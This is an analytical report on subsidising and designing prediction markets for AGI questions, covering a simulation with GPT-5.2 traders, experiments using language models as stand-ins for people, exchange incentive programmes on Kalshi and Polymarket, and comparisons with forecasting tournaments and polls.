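Each market had ten traders, each run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and given $10,000. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately learned how often the event had come up in 200 random draws at that probability. They then traded Yes and No shares for ten rounds through an order book like Kalshi's.

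After the last round, traders divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half of the markets, the event resolved after two years. Over that time, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one returned 20% on average. In the other half, the event resolved after four days, when both assets had earned almost nothing. Where positions earned interest, they earned the same rate as the safe asset.

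| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Average gap between the final price and traders' mean belief | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
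| Final spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Total traded | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error without interest and 0.12 points with interest, or 83% less. The simulation also recorded traders' beliefs, which exchange data can't show. Prices moved away from those beliefs by about as much as they moved away from the truth, so traders had the information to correct the errors but didn't.

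Interest had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth held in contracts from 16.9% to 61.6%. Most of this difference did not show up in trading volume. The two-year markets without interest had 89% of the volume of the four-day markets but less than a quarter of the money committed at the end, partly because traders reduced their positions in the last rounds to free up cash for the other assets. Interest did little to narrow the final spread, which stayed about a cent wider than in the four-day markets.

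The accuracy result is less robust than the participation result because it depends on using the price of the last trade. When Maresca used the midpoint between the bid and the ask instead, the wait added only 0.40 points to the final error, which could easily have been chance, and the benefit of interest was no longer statistically significant.

### Why the bias was so small

The theory predicted a bias of about 6 points toward 50%, while Maresca found a 0.72-point rise in the average error, whatever its direction. The first figure is eight times the second, but they aren't directly comparable because prices can shift without changing the average error. For example, if an event has a 5% chance, and half of its markets close at 3 cents and half at 7, the average error is 2 cents. If a long wait raises every price by 2 cents, to 5 and 9, the average error is still 2 cents.

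The shift in the simulated prices could therefore have been larger than 0.72 points. If errors in the four-day markets followed a bell curve centered on the truth, a shift of about 2.2 points, still well short of 6, would have raised the average error by 0.72 points.

Another possible reason is that the simulated traders accepted returns that, in theory, they should have refused. For example, an event with a 5% chance might have a Yes price of 7.8 cents, an error typical of the two-year markets without interest. A No share then costs 92.2 cents and returns 3% on average over two years, while the safe asset paid 8%. Traders should have refused to buy No until the Yes price reached 12 cents. Yet traders in these markets ended up with about 17,000 No shares, each matched by a Yes share. Some may have bought shares to resell in a later round and failed to find a buyer.

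They also bet heavily when there was almost no wait. Under logarithmic utility, traders who relied only on their own 200 draws would have put about 13% of their wealth into contracts. In the four-day markets, GPT-5.2 put in 75%. The prompts gave half of the traders a high tolerance for risk, which explains some of the difference.

Maresca argues that language models tend to be more rational than people, so they should be more sensitive to the cost of waiting, which would make the finding of a small bias more convincing. But the models were willing to earn 3% when they could have earned 8%, which suggests the opposite.

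Exchange data suggest a larger bias. Maresca puts the bias that Page and Clemen found in Intrade contracts with more than 100 days left at 4.7 to 10.9 points, though that range is uncertain. Gebele and Matthes estimated discounts of 3% to 7% a year on Polymarket, which would take 6 to 12 cents off a 95-cent share with two years left. These estimates probably overstate the effect of waiting, because real traders also know less about distant events. The simulation avoids that problem by giving traders the same evidence whatever the wait, but it probably understates the effect because its traders were so willing to tie up their money. The true effect for people is probably in between.

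### Language models as stand-ins for people

In other experiments, language models have traded too little. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit on the price they should accept. If everyone traded sensibly, six units would change hands at about $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this outcome within five rounds.

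Prices did not fully converge on $2.00 in any of the three groups of models. In the last round, the spread of prices around $2.00 was 3.5% in Smith's experiment, 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's traders kept improving their offers by a cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had made a deal. They captured only 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade. Struski and colleagues warn against using models in place of people without first checking them against human results.

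Results on bubbles are also mixed. Maresca cites an experiment in which models priced an asset near its true value in a setting where people usually produce a bubble. But in the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models produced bubbles.

Traders in a scoring-rule market don't have to haggle, since a formula always sets a price. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three models, each with part of the information needed to work out the answer, took turns trading in a market run by a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The subsidy was small, at most about £69 in a market that opened at 50%, but each trader had £1,000 and could easily move the price.

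The hardest version was a logic puzzle. A company had sales targets in three countries, and the contract paid Yes if it met exactly two of them. It met all three. Each trader knew only that the company had met its targets in two of the countries, and so began with a 50% estimate.

The traders can still work out the answer from each other's trades. The first trader, who knows about countries B and C, sets the price at 50%. The others can infer that the company did not miss both of those targets, because the first trader would then have set the price at zero. The second trader knows about A and C. If the company had met A and missed C, this trader would have inferred that it met B and raised the price to 100%. Since the price stays at 50%, the third trader, who knows that the company met A and B, can infer that it met C too. The price should then fall to zero.

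The models rarely managed this. The median final price gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in a harder one and 50% in this puzzle, no better than a coin toss. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on the other versions but not on this one, though fewer of their markets were confidently wrong. Galanis notes that most people also manage no more than about two steps of this kind of reasoning. Running the markets longer and letting traders comment publicly made no detectable difference.

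Language models can trade too much or too little, depending on the setup. They are useful for testing whether a market rule could work, but unreliable for estimating how much it would affect people.

### From random draws to an AGI contract

Maresca's markets would differ from markets on AGI even if GPT-5.2 traded exactly like a person. With 200 draws, about two-thirds of traders would estimate a 5% chance to within roughly 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can sample the arrival of AGI 200 times, and estimates of the chance that it arrives by a given date differ by tens of percentage points. Large disagreements can make people trade despite a long wait, so participation might fall less in a market on AGI.

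Interest might also help less in real markets than in the simulation. In the simulation, interest depended on the price at the end of the tenth round, so traders knew almost exactly what they would earn. On Kalshi, the price of an AGI contract can fall for years, and the interest falls with it. The simulation's risky asset returned 10% a year, less than some investors expect from AI stocks. Maresca also dropped cautious traders after a trial run in which they rarely bought contracts. The prompt told the remaining traders that they were in an experiment about prediction markets, whereas real traders first have to decide that an AGI contract is worth their attention.

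Maresca chose probabilities of 5% and 95% because the theory predicts some of the largest distortions there. For a contract near 45 cents, the price should lean only slightly toward 50%, and the main harm from a long wait is that people with moderate views don't trade. The participation result is therefore more relevant to Kalshi's contract than the accuracy result.

The simulated traders also included no insiders, had no disputes about what counted as the event, and had no reason to expect the event to change the value of money. Interest doesn't address such disputes or expectations, and it could make insider trading worse, because more money in the market gives an insider more to win.

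### Three people and eight outcomes

Laboratory experiments with people have mostly tested trading rules. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared four ways for a group of three to make a forecast. Groups this small are close to realistic for AI markets, since ten accounts traded Polymarket's AGI contract in the six days that Struct recorded.

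In the simple task, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each person privately saw two to four flips, and the group had to forecast another flip. In the complex task, there were three coins, two of them correlated, and eight possible results. The players were Caltech students who earned about $35 each, and each method ran for 32 periods per task.

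The double auction was an order book with a contract for each result. The market scoring rule worked like Hanson's LMSR. In the pari-mutuel, as at a racetrack, people who bet on the correct result shared the pot. In the iterated poll, each person stated probabilities, saw the group's average and revised, five times in all. Everyone then received the same payment, based on the accuracy of the final average.

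The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the best possible forecast from all the flips combined. It also shows how often each group beat a forecast based only on the coins' known odds.

| Method | Error, two results | Error, eight results | Beat the known odds, two results | Beat the known odds, eight results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
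| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 36% | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |

With two possible results, the double auction and the poll did about equally well. The scoring rule did worst, though the evidence for that is weak. With eight possible results, the poll and the scoring rule clearly beat the double auction, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. The journal version, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also emphasizes the poll's advantage over the double auction when information is complex. But even the poll usually did worse than a forecast that ignored the flips.

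The double auction failed partly because three people couldn't keep track of eight contracts. The chances of three heads and three tails didn't depend on anything the flips could reveal, so anyone could have calculated them and corrected the prices. Yet the double auction's prices for these two outcomes were less accurate than any other method's. Kalshi displayed a higher price for AGI by 2029 than for AGI by 2030, which looks like a similar failure of attention.

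Subsidies helped people take part. In the unsubsidized pari-mutuel, nobody bet in nine of the 32 periods of the complex task. The subsidized scoring rule and poll cost the experimenters about 26 cents per person per period in the simple task and 35 cents in the complex one.

The poll had two further advantages over the scoring rule. Its players had no reason to mislead each other, because they all gained from an accurate final average. Healy and colleagues counted three people in the poll who first moved the forecast away from the best available one and later toward it, compared with five under the scoring rule and 14 in the double auction. Averaging also limited the damage from a confused player, whereas in a scoring-rule market the last trader's opinion becomes the published forecast.

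A sponsor would find the poll harder to budget for than an LMSR, whose maximum loss stays the same however many people trade. The poll pays everyone the full amount, including people who add nothing, so its cost grows with the size of the group.

### Vague beliefs and sticky opening prices

Later experiments don't produce a single ranking of methods. Jian and Sami (2012) found in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that scoring-rule markets were more accurate when people traded in a fixed order. The order book did best in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, where people had to interpret ambiguous news. Prices tended to overreact to bad news and underreact to good news. Both tendencies were weakest in double auctions, where buyers' and sellers' mistakes offset each other.

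The basic finding that markets pool private information is less secure than it once seemed. It rests partly on a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate the experiment's key results in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

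Many people can't put a single probability on AGI the way they can on a coin flip. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies traders who have a range of probabilities in mind and judge each trade by the worst case within it. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of AGI by some date is between 20% and 60%. At a price of 30 or 50 cents, buying looks bad if the chance is 20% and selling looks bad if it is 60%, so the trader leaves the price unchanged.

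If everyone thinks this way, the price stays where the sponsor set it, and traders learn nothing from each other. In the laboratory, markets with a common type of contract pooled information less well when traders had imprecise probabilities, and the opening price affected the result. Galanis and colleagues identified contracts that avoid the problem, and these worked in the experiment. But they proved that no contract avoids it for every way information might be divided among traders.

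A long wait can also leave an opening price uncorrected. Paying interest would help with that, but it would not give someone who puts the probability between 20% and 60% a reason to trade at 30 cents.

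## Subsidy programmes that exchanges have run

Kalshi pays interest on its AGI contracts, because its programme covers every market. Polymarket pays a slightly higher rate, but only on contracts it selects, and none of the 13 events on its list in March 2026 was about AI. Both exchanges also pay people to post offers, and can direct that money to any contract they choose.

### Interest, and the loophole in it

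Kalshi pays 3.5% interest on each customer's cash and positions, which it values at midnight using the last traded prices. Only US customers whose balance averages at least $250 over the month qualify. Accounts in Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract had traded about $155 each, and a Kalshi customer who made one bet of that size and kept no other money there would earn no interest.

The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi launched the program, but it can change at any time, so someone who buys a contract that runs to 2030 can't be sure of earning it throughout. Kalshi also offers 7% on perpetual futures, which are contracts that track the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. That offer ends once payouts reach $7 million. If the AGI contract at 45 cents paid 7%, a trader who requires 10% a year would stay out only if they put the chance of an announcement between about 38% and 51%, instead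 of between 30% and 57%.

Polymarket pays traders 4% on the value of their positions in eligible markets, using money from its own treasury. These markets cover political events such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin leaves office before 2027. Once an hour, at a random moment, Polymarket calculates the value of each trader's position by multiplying their Yes and No shares by the current prices and adding the results.

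Paying traders a yearly reward on the value of their shares pays people who have no opinion on the outcome. In Polymarket's example, a trader holds 30,000 Yes shares at 53 cents and 10,000 No shares at 45 cents. Together they are worth $20,400 and earn 4%, or $816 a year. The No shares cancel out 10,000 of the Yes shares, but those pairs still earn $392, nearly half of the reward.

A trader with $100,000 can convert it into 100,000 Yes shares and 100,000 No shares, collect about $4,000 a year, and convert the shares back at any time. The trader takes the risk that Polymarket fails or stops paying, but has no stake in the event. These Yes–No pairs need never pass through the order book, so they provide no information about the event's probability. They do add to open interest, which could make the program look successful.

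Polymarket could pay only on the difference between a trader's Yes and No holdings, but a trader could get around this by keeping the Yes shares in one account and the No shares in another. Kalshi avoids the problem by paying the same rate on idle cash as on open positions, so holding a Yes share and a No share together earns no more than holding the dollar that backs them.

### How rewards for posting offers work

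Under Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each standing order earns points according to its size and its closeness to the midpoint:

points = size × ((v − s)/v)²

Here s is the order's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that qualifies, both in cents.

Suppose Polymarket's AGI contract has a midpoint of 12 cents and a reward pool of $30 a day for orders within 3 cents of the midpoint. Elena offers to buy 500 shares at 11 cents and sell 500 at 13, which earns 500 × (2/3)², or 222 points, on each side. Farid offers 1,000 shares on each side at 2 cents from the midpoint, which earns 1,000 × (1/3)², or 111 points, on each side. Elena collects $20 a day and Farid $10, although Farid offers twice as many shares.

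Polymarket checks the order book once a minute, at a random moment, and divides the pool in proportion to points at each check. If Elena posted her offers for only half the day, she would get $10 and Farid $20. A trader's score is normally the lower of the points for their buy offers and their sell offers, which encourages them to post both. One-sided offers earn a third of their points while the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, and nothing outside that range. An AGI contract at 12 cents could soon fall below 10 cents as its deadline approaches.

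The payout depends only on a trader's share of the points, so someone who posted the smallest qualifying orders all day with no competitors would collect the whole $30. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* guards against this by requiring a minimum depth, set between 100 and 20,000 contracts, on both sides of the market. Kalshi checks the depth every second and reduces the payout for each check that falls short. A trader with a 20% share of a $100 pool would receive $16 instead of $20 if depth fell short in a fifth of the checks.

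Kalshi's formula gives traders less reason to narrow the spread than Polymarket's does, because it measures an order's distance from a price near the best order on the same side. In April, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 had a bid of 54 cents and an ask of 62. Those orders were 4 cents from the midpoint, so they would earn nothing under a Polymarket limit of 3 cents, but on Kalshi they could earn full credit if they were large enough. Competition might still narrow the spread, since a trader who posts a big enough order at a better price lowers everyone else's score.

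Under Kalshi's *Liquidity and Volume Incentive Programs*, all Kalshi markets are potentially eligible for incentives of $1 to $1,000 per market per day, but each incentive pool covers a specific market for set dates. The whole program is due to end on January 1, 2027, three years before the deadline of the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030.

### Offers that vanish when news arrives

On most Polymarket contracts, an order starts earning points as soon as a trader posts it, and a trader who withdraws it loses only the points it would have earned while it was gone. Elena could run a program that monitors the news and cancels her offers within a second of an announcement.

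Leaving the market for an hour would cost her about 83 cents in rewards. If she stayed, and someone bought 500 shares from her at 13 cents just after OpenAI announced AGI, she would lose $435, or about three weeks of rewards. The sponsor therefore gets a narrow spread on quiet days, but perhaps no offers in the minutes after important news.

Offers that traders can cancel may still be worth subsidizing. People who check the AGI price once a month will nearly always see it on a quiet day, and traders will post offers for a smaller subsidy if they can cancel them. *ChatGPT + $20k + Grammys*, a trader's blog post, explains that Kalshi's rewards offset what traders lose to better-informed ones when they post close offers in a quiet market.

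### Market makers with duties

An exchange can pay a firm to commit to keeping offers in a market. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required firms to quote in designated contracts during specified hours. The program applied to all Kalshi markets from March 2024 to March 2026, with an option to extend. In return for quoting, firms get financial benefits and reduced fees, according to Kalshi's *Market Maker Program*.

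Market makers with quoting duties can also hold larger positions. Kalshi (2024) told the CFTC that it could impose limits on a member with more than 25,000 contracts at one strike, such as a single deadline, but that these market makers would have a higher threshold. The 25,000 level applied to several AI contracts, including one on Ray Kurzweil's prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029. It could matter to a sponsor running a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) through an ordinary account. If the market opened at 50 cents and traders pushed it to 99, a sponsor whose maximum loss was only about $3,800 would reach 25,000 contracts.

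Kalshi also runs auctions in which approved firms bid the lowest payment they would accept for meeting its requirements in a group of contracts. In June 2026, Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* listed nine such groups, including hourly New York weather, commodity prices and things Donald Trump might say. None covered AI, and six of the nine had only one paid firm. A sponsor would at least learn from an auction for the AGI contracts how much a guaranteed spread costs.

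A sponsor probably can't arrange a subsidy privately on a regulated US exchange. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), exchanges should use disclosed, objective criteria for discounts and rebates and avoid one-off or preferential deals.

### Who pays for AI contracts

Exchanges have spent little of their own money on subsidizing AI markets. *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*, a LessWrong post written before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, put Polymarket's liquidity rewards at an average of $17,000 a day, of which $5 went to a contract on whether an AI would win gold at that Olympiad. The post asked donors for $55,000 to pay $30 a day on each of ten AI contracts for six months. Its author, who traded on Polymarket and stood to gain from the rewards, offered not to trade in those markets.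 There is no published result.

In August 2026, Polymarket set aside $300,000 for five-minute bitcoin contracts, enough to fund the ten AI contracts for 1,000 days. The exchange has a commercial reason to prefer bitcoin, because the same customers can bet on a new contract every five minutes and Polymarket can charge fees each time.

Anyone can now sponsor offers on any Polymarket market, including those on AI, according to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*. In an example from TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*, a sponsor deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, so the money lasts ten days. The sponsor earns nothing directly. TradeInformer suggests that the most likely sponsor is someone with a large position in a thin market, who could then sell more easily whether or not the price became more accurate.

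*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a post on the Substack newsletter Empiricrafting, asks AI laboratories, technology companies and donors to sponsor these markets. It proposes contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations, settled using official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. A translator could use a contract on translators' wages as insurance. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how much sponsorship an informative price would require.

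### What anyone has measured

In 2023, Ezra Brodey tried to subsidize real-money markets on subjects like these in a small pilot. Brodey, who had run markets for another exchange, sought $8,000 through Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, to run an automated market maker on Polymarket. Polymarket would accept only contracts that resolved by the end of the year, which ruled out long-term questions about AI.

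Brodey spent about $6,000 across six markets. The only AI market, on the size of GPT-4, received $305. The program traded about $76,000 and lost about $4,400 at the prices of the time, two-thirds of it in one market on Ukraine's counter-offensive. Spreads narrowed while the program was running. But the pilot had no comparison group of similar unsubsidized markets, and Brodey did not test whether prices became more accurate.

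Parshant (2025) compared people who supplied liquidity to Polymarket's early automated pools with those who later posted offers on its order book. The order-book group made significantly more money and adjusted their offers both to collect platform rewards and to control their risk. These findings show that traders respond to the reward formula, but they don't measure how the rewards affected spreads or accuracy.

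The evidence on interest payments is a simulation by Maresca and a comparison of the two exchanges by Gebele and Matthes. The comparison can't separate the effect of interest from the effects of other differences between the exchanges. There is no published before-and-after study of how either exchange's interest, liquidity rewards or designated market makers affected accuracy, on AI contracts or any others.

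### What $140,000 buys

Paying 4% a year on $1 million of open interest for 3.5 years costs $140,000, or about $147,000 with compounding. If the exchange keeps the money in Treasury bills and passes the yield on to traders, the sponsor pays only the interest above that yield. If the program attracts twice as much money to the contract, it costs twice as much.

The table shows other ways to spend $140,000 on the same contract.

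| Method | What $140,000 buys |
|---|---|
| Interest at 4% | 3.5 years on $1 million of open interest |
| Rewards for posting offers | About $108 a day for 1,294 days |
| LMSR opening at 50 cents | About 8,000 shares for sale before the price rises by a cent |
| Research at $100 an hour | 1,400 hours, or 20 people working 20 hours a year each |

The sponsor of the LMSR would lose at most $140,000 and may get some of it back, whereas interest can't be recovered once paid. But an AGI market whose traders exchange a few hundred shares a week needs far less depth than 8,000 shares for each one-cent change in price.

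An LMSR, which pays traders for information, works better if the sponsor also pays them interest for waiting until the market resolves. In the earlier example of a $1,000 study, the sponsor had to risk about $69,000 when the trader required a 10% annual return and earned no interest. If the sponsor also paid 10% a year on the trader's original stake, the sponsor's maximum loss on the LMSR would fall to about $5,000, and the interest would cost about $2,700.

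In practice, the sponsor would have to offer the interest to everyone in the market, and a 10% rate would attract people holding pairs of Yes and No shares. Paying the trader $1,000 for the study and publishing it would be far cheaper, if the sponsor knew whom to pay.

### Making locked money useful

Traders' stakes can also earn a return outside the exchange. In *What About Polymarket 4% Holding Rewards?*, Robin Markets advertises 6% a year from its vault for Polymarket shares, on top of Polymarket's own 4%. In principle, a vault that holds equal numbers of Yes and No shares can convert them to cash and lend it out. Depositors would then depend on the borrowers to repay, as well as on Polymarket.

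Antweiler's proposal to invest traders' stakes would be safer for the exchange if it paid winners in shares of the fund, with one fund share behind each Yes–No pair. This would also correct the price that some traders would be willing to pay. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of happening, and would double the fund's value but halve the value of a dollar to an investor. These effects cancel, so the investor would value a Yes share at 30% of a fund share, compared with 18 cents for an ordinary contract that pays a dollar. But a translator to whom a dollar would be worth twice as much after AGI would value the Yes share at 63% of a fund share, which is further from the true chance than their valuation of the ordinary contract.

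Manifold lets users add play money to a market's pool. It has also lent users back part of their stakes so that they could bet again before a long-running market resolved. Such loans are harder to offer with real money. An exchange that lent 30 cents against a No share worth 55 cents in an AGI market would be safe if the price moved gradually, but an AGI announcement could make the share worthless before the exchange had time to sell it.

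Market makers would have to lock up less money if they quoted only on request. A trader who wants 5,000 shares asks several firms for a price, and the firms have a few seconds to answer. They don't have to leave offers open to the next person with news. The public would have no price to use as a forecast until somebody asked, but a sponsor could pay for quotes at noon every Monday and publish them. After the pilot, Brodey came to favor a similar approach, in which a trader makes large offers at regular intervals instead of a program making small ones all the time.

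### Paying AI agents to trade

A subsidy too small to interest a skilled person might be enough for an AI agent. If an agent could do the $1,000 study for $10, then in the example without interest, the sponsor would have to risk about $690 instead of $69,000. Sponsors could then afford markets on hundreds of narrow questions about AI. The agent's owner would want compensation for locking up money, so the price would still not fully reach the agent's estimate.

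The objection is that the sponsor could give the agent $10 and read its answer. This would cost less than the subsidy, and the sponsor would get the reasoning as well as a number, without waiting.

The case for a market is stronger when the sponsor doesn't know who has the information. Brodey's grant application gives the example of an OpenAI employee with secret knowledge about AGI, who would probably not join a forecasting site to correct its estimate but might join Polymarket to make $8,000 quickly. Exchanges now ban that kind of trading, but an outside researcher with an unusual idea could still join to profit from it. A sponsor who hires agents already knows where to find them, so this reason for using a market doesn't apply.

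*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* also argues that traders are more careful because they risk their own money. It contrasts them with economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute paid to take a survey, and who had almost nothing to lose by being wrong. That argument applies to an agent only if its owner puts up the stake, because the owner loses no money on a wrong forecast if the sponsor puts it up.

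Agents built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes. A commenter on the post warned that a handful of sponsors with similar views could produce "a deep, confident, narrow price" that added no new information. A thousand copies of one model trading an AGI contract could have the same effect, and the narrow spread and high volume would make the price look more trustworthy than a single forecast from that model.

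## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels compared with markets

A sponsor can ask forecasters for probabilities and reward the accurate ones, instead of paying people or AI agents to trade. In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions, revise their answers as news arrives, and get a Brier score or a similar score on each question that resolves. The organizer combines their answers to each question into one forecast.

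### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them, but organizers can usually do better by giving more weight to recent answers, which keeps the forecast current, and to people with good records. If three people answer 20%, 30% and 70%, the average is 40%, but it rises to 52% if the third person gets three times the weight of the other two. In a market, influence depends largely on money, so a rich newcomer can have more influence than a skilled forecaster with $100.

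Organizers may then push the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had all three pieces, and knew they were independent, would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3) and arrive at 93%. A common formula for the adjustment is:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

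Here p is the average, and organizers set a to the value that worked best on past questions. In this example, setting a to 3 gives the correct 93%. But if all three forecasters had read the same news story, 70% would have been correct and the adjusted forecast would have been too high.

Extremizing AGI forecasts is risky because forecasters rely on much of the same public evidence and few similar questions have resolved. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 would change a panel's 20% chance of AGI by some date to 6%.

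### No counterparty and no stake

Nobody in a tournament loses money to an insider, so there is no bid-ask spread to widen. Insiders also have less reason to take part, because they can't earn more by betting more.

A long wait for payment discourages forecasters from putting in effort. A $100 payment due when Kalshi's 2030 contract ends is worth $71 today to someone who requires a 10% annual return. But the wait reduces every possible payment by the same proportion, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. In a market, the same wait can stop a trader from correcting the price at all.

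Paying forecasters in money does not solve the problem that AGI might change what money is worth. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 30% and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if AGI arrives. Under a Brier rule that pays in dollars, they do best by reporting 18%, which is also the most they would pay for a Yes share. Rewarding forecasters with points or public recognition might distort the forecast less.

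Participants put up no stake, so the sponsor can't charge them for bad forecasts and ends up paying people who know nothing. Suppose the sponsor pays a fixed sum multiplied by one minus the Brier score. Anyone can collect three-quarters of that sum by answering 50%. The $1,000 study in the earlier example, which moves an estimate from 50% to either 80% or 20%, lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. For that improvement to cover the study's cost, the fixed sum must be about $11,100. The sponsor would then pay an average of $9,300 to someone who did the study and $8,300 to someone who didn't.

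If the forecaster has to wait until 2030 and requires a 10% annual return, the fixed sum rises to about $15,600. The sponsor of a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) would have to risk $69,000 to pay for the same study, because traders also need compensation for locking up a stake. But the tournament owes money to every participant, so with five participants it could cost up to $78,000.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

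A sponsor can cap the cost by offering a fixed prize, but then participants want to beat each other and may stop reporting honestly. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 30% chance, and the best score on that one question wins $1,000. If they all report 30%, each expects to win $100 on average. If one of them reports zero while the others report 30%, that person wins the whole prize whenever the event doesn't happen, and so expects $700 on average.

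Asking many unrelated questions weakens the temptation to exaggerate, because a person who exaggerates on all of them will probably lose. But AI questions are related, so someone who exaggerated the speed of progress on every question in 2025 could have finished first, and the ranking would not show whether they had insight or had gambled.

There is little evidence that exaggerating forecasts improves average scores. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) compares the methods of AI forecasting bots that competed on its site in spring 2026. Bots that moved their forecasts closer to 0% or 100% tended to score lower, though this could be chance. The comparison doesn't rule out an incentive to exaggerate, since exaggerating can raise a bot's chance of coming first even if it lowers the bot's average score.

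### Random assignment to markets or polls

The best direct comparison of the two methods comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events over two seasons, either in markets or in "prediction polls", where they stated probabilities. Traders used an order book and competed for the highest earnings, while poll participants worked alone or in teams and competed for the best Brier score.

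Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and good forecasters, then recalibrated the result. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*.

The polls' advantage can't be due to superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the analysis excluded them.

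The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions. This is the most relevant finding for a sponsor, because an AGI contract with a 2030 deadline spends years in that phase. The pattern fits the theory that traders avoid tying up their budgets, but it would also appear if the market had barely started trading. The traders were also competing for rank, not investing their savings, so the experiment could not test whether large sums of real money improve prices.

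### Comparisons across platforms

Newer comparisons cover far more questions but lack random assignment. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration on every platform would not show which platform forecasts best, because each chooses its own questions and, as Asterisk found, few overlap.

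ForecastBench avoids that problem by giving the same questions to many forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, runs it to compare AI systems with people. Some of its questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and forecasters see the current price or combined forecast before they answer.

Any forecaster could therefore match the market by copying it, but most did worse. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the market figure they had seen. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The top AI system and the median superforecaster came closest.

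This result supports market prices only as part of a group, because some of the figures that forecasters failed to beat came from Metaculus, which has no traders and is another kind of poll. The questions also came from platforms with active users. Forecasters might find it easier to beat the price of a contract that trades 11 times in six days.

### What forecasters expected from AI in 2022

Forecasts of AI progress have not always been too slow. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that the forecasts tended to predict faster progress than occurred.

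The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, produced the opposite error. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics, and encouraged them to persuade each other. For questions about outcomes too far in the future to check, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

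By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
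| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. One reason may be that superforecasters also expected less change than experts on other subjects, where they were closer to the truth. For example, superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

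The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters did not beat formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to what people thought about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. An organizer can weight forecasters by their record on short-term questions, but so far there is little evidence that this identifies the people to trust on long-term ones.

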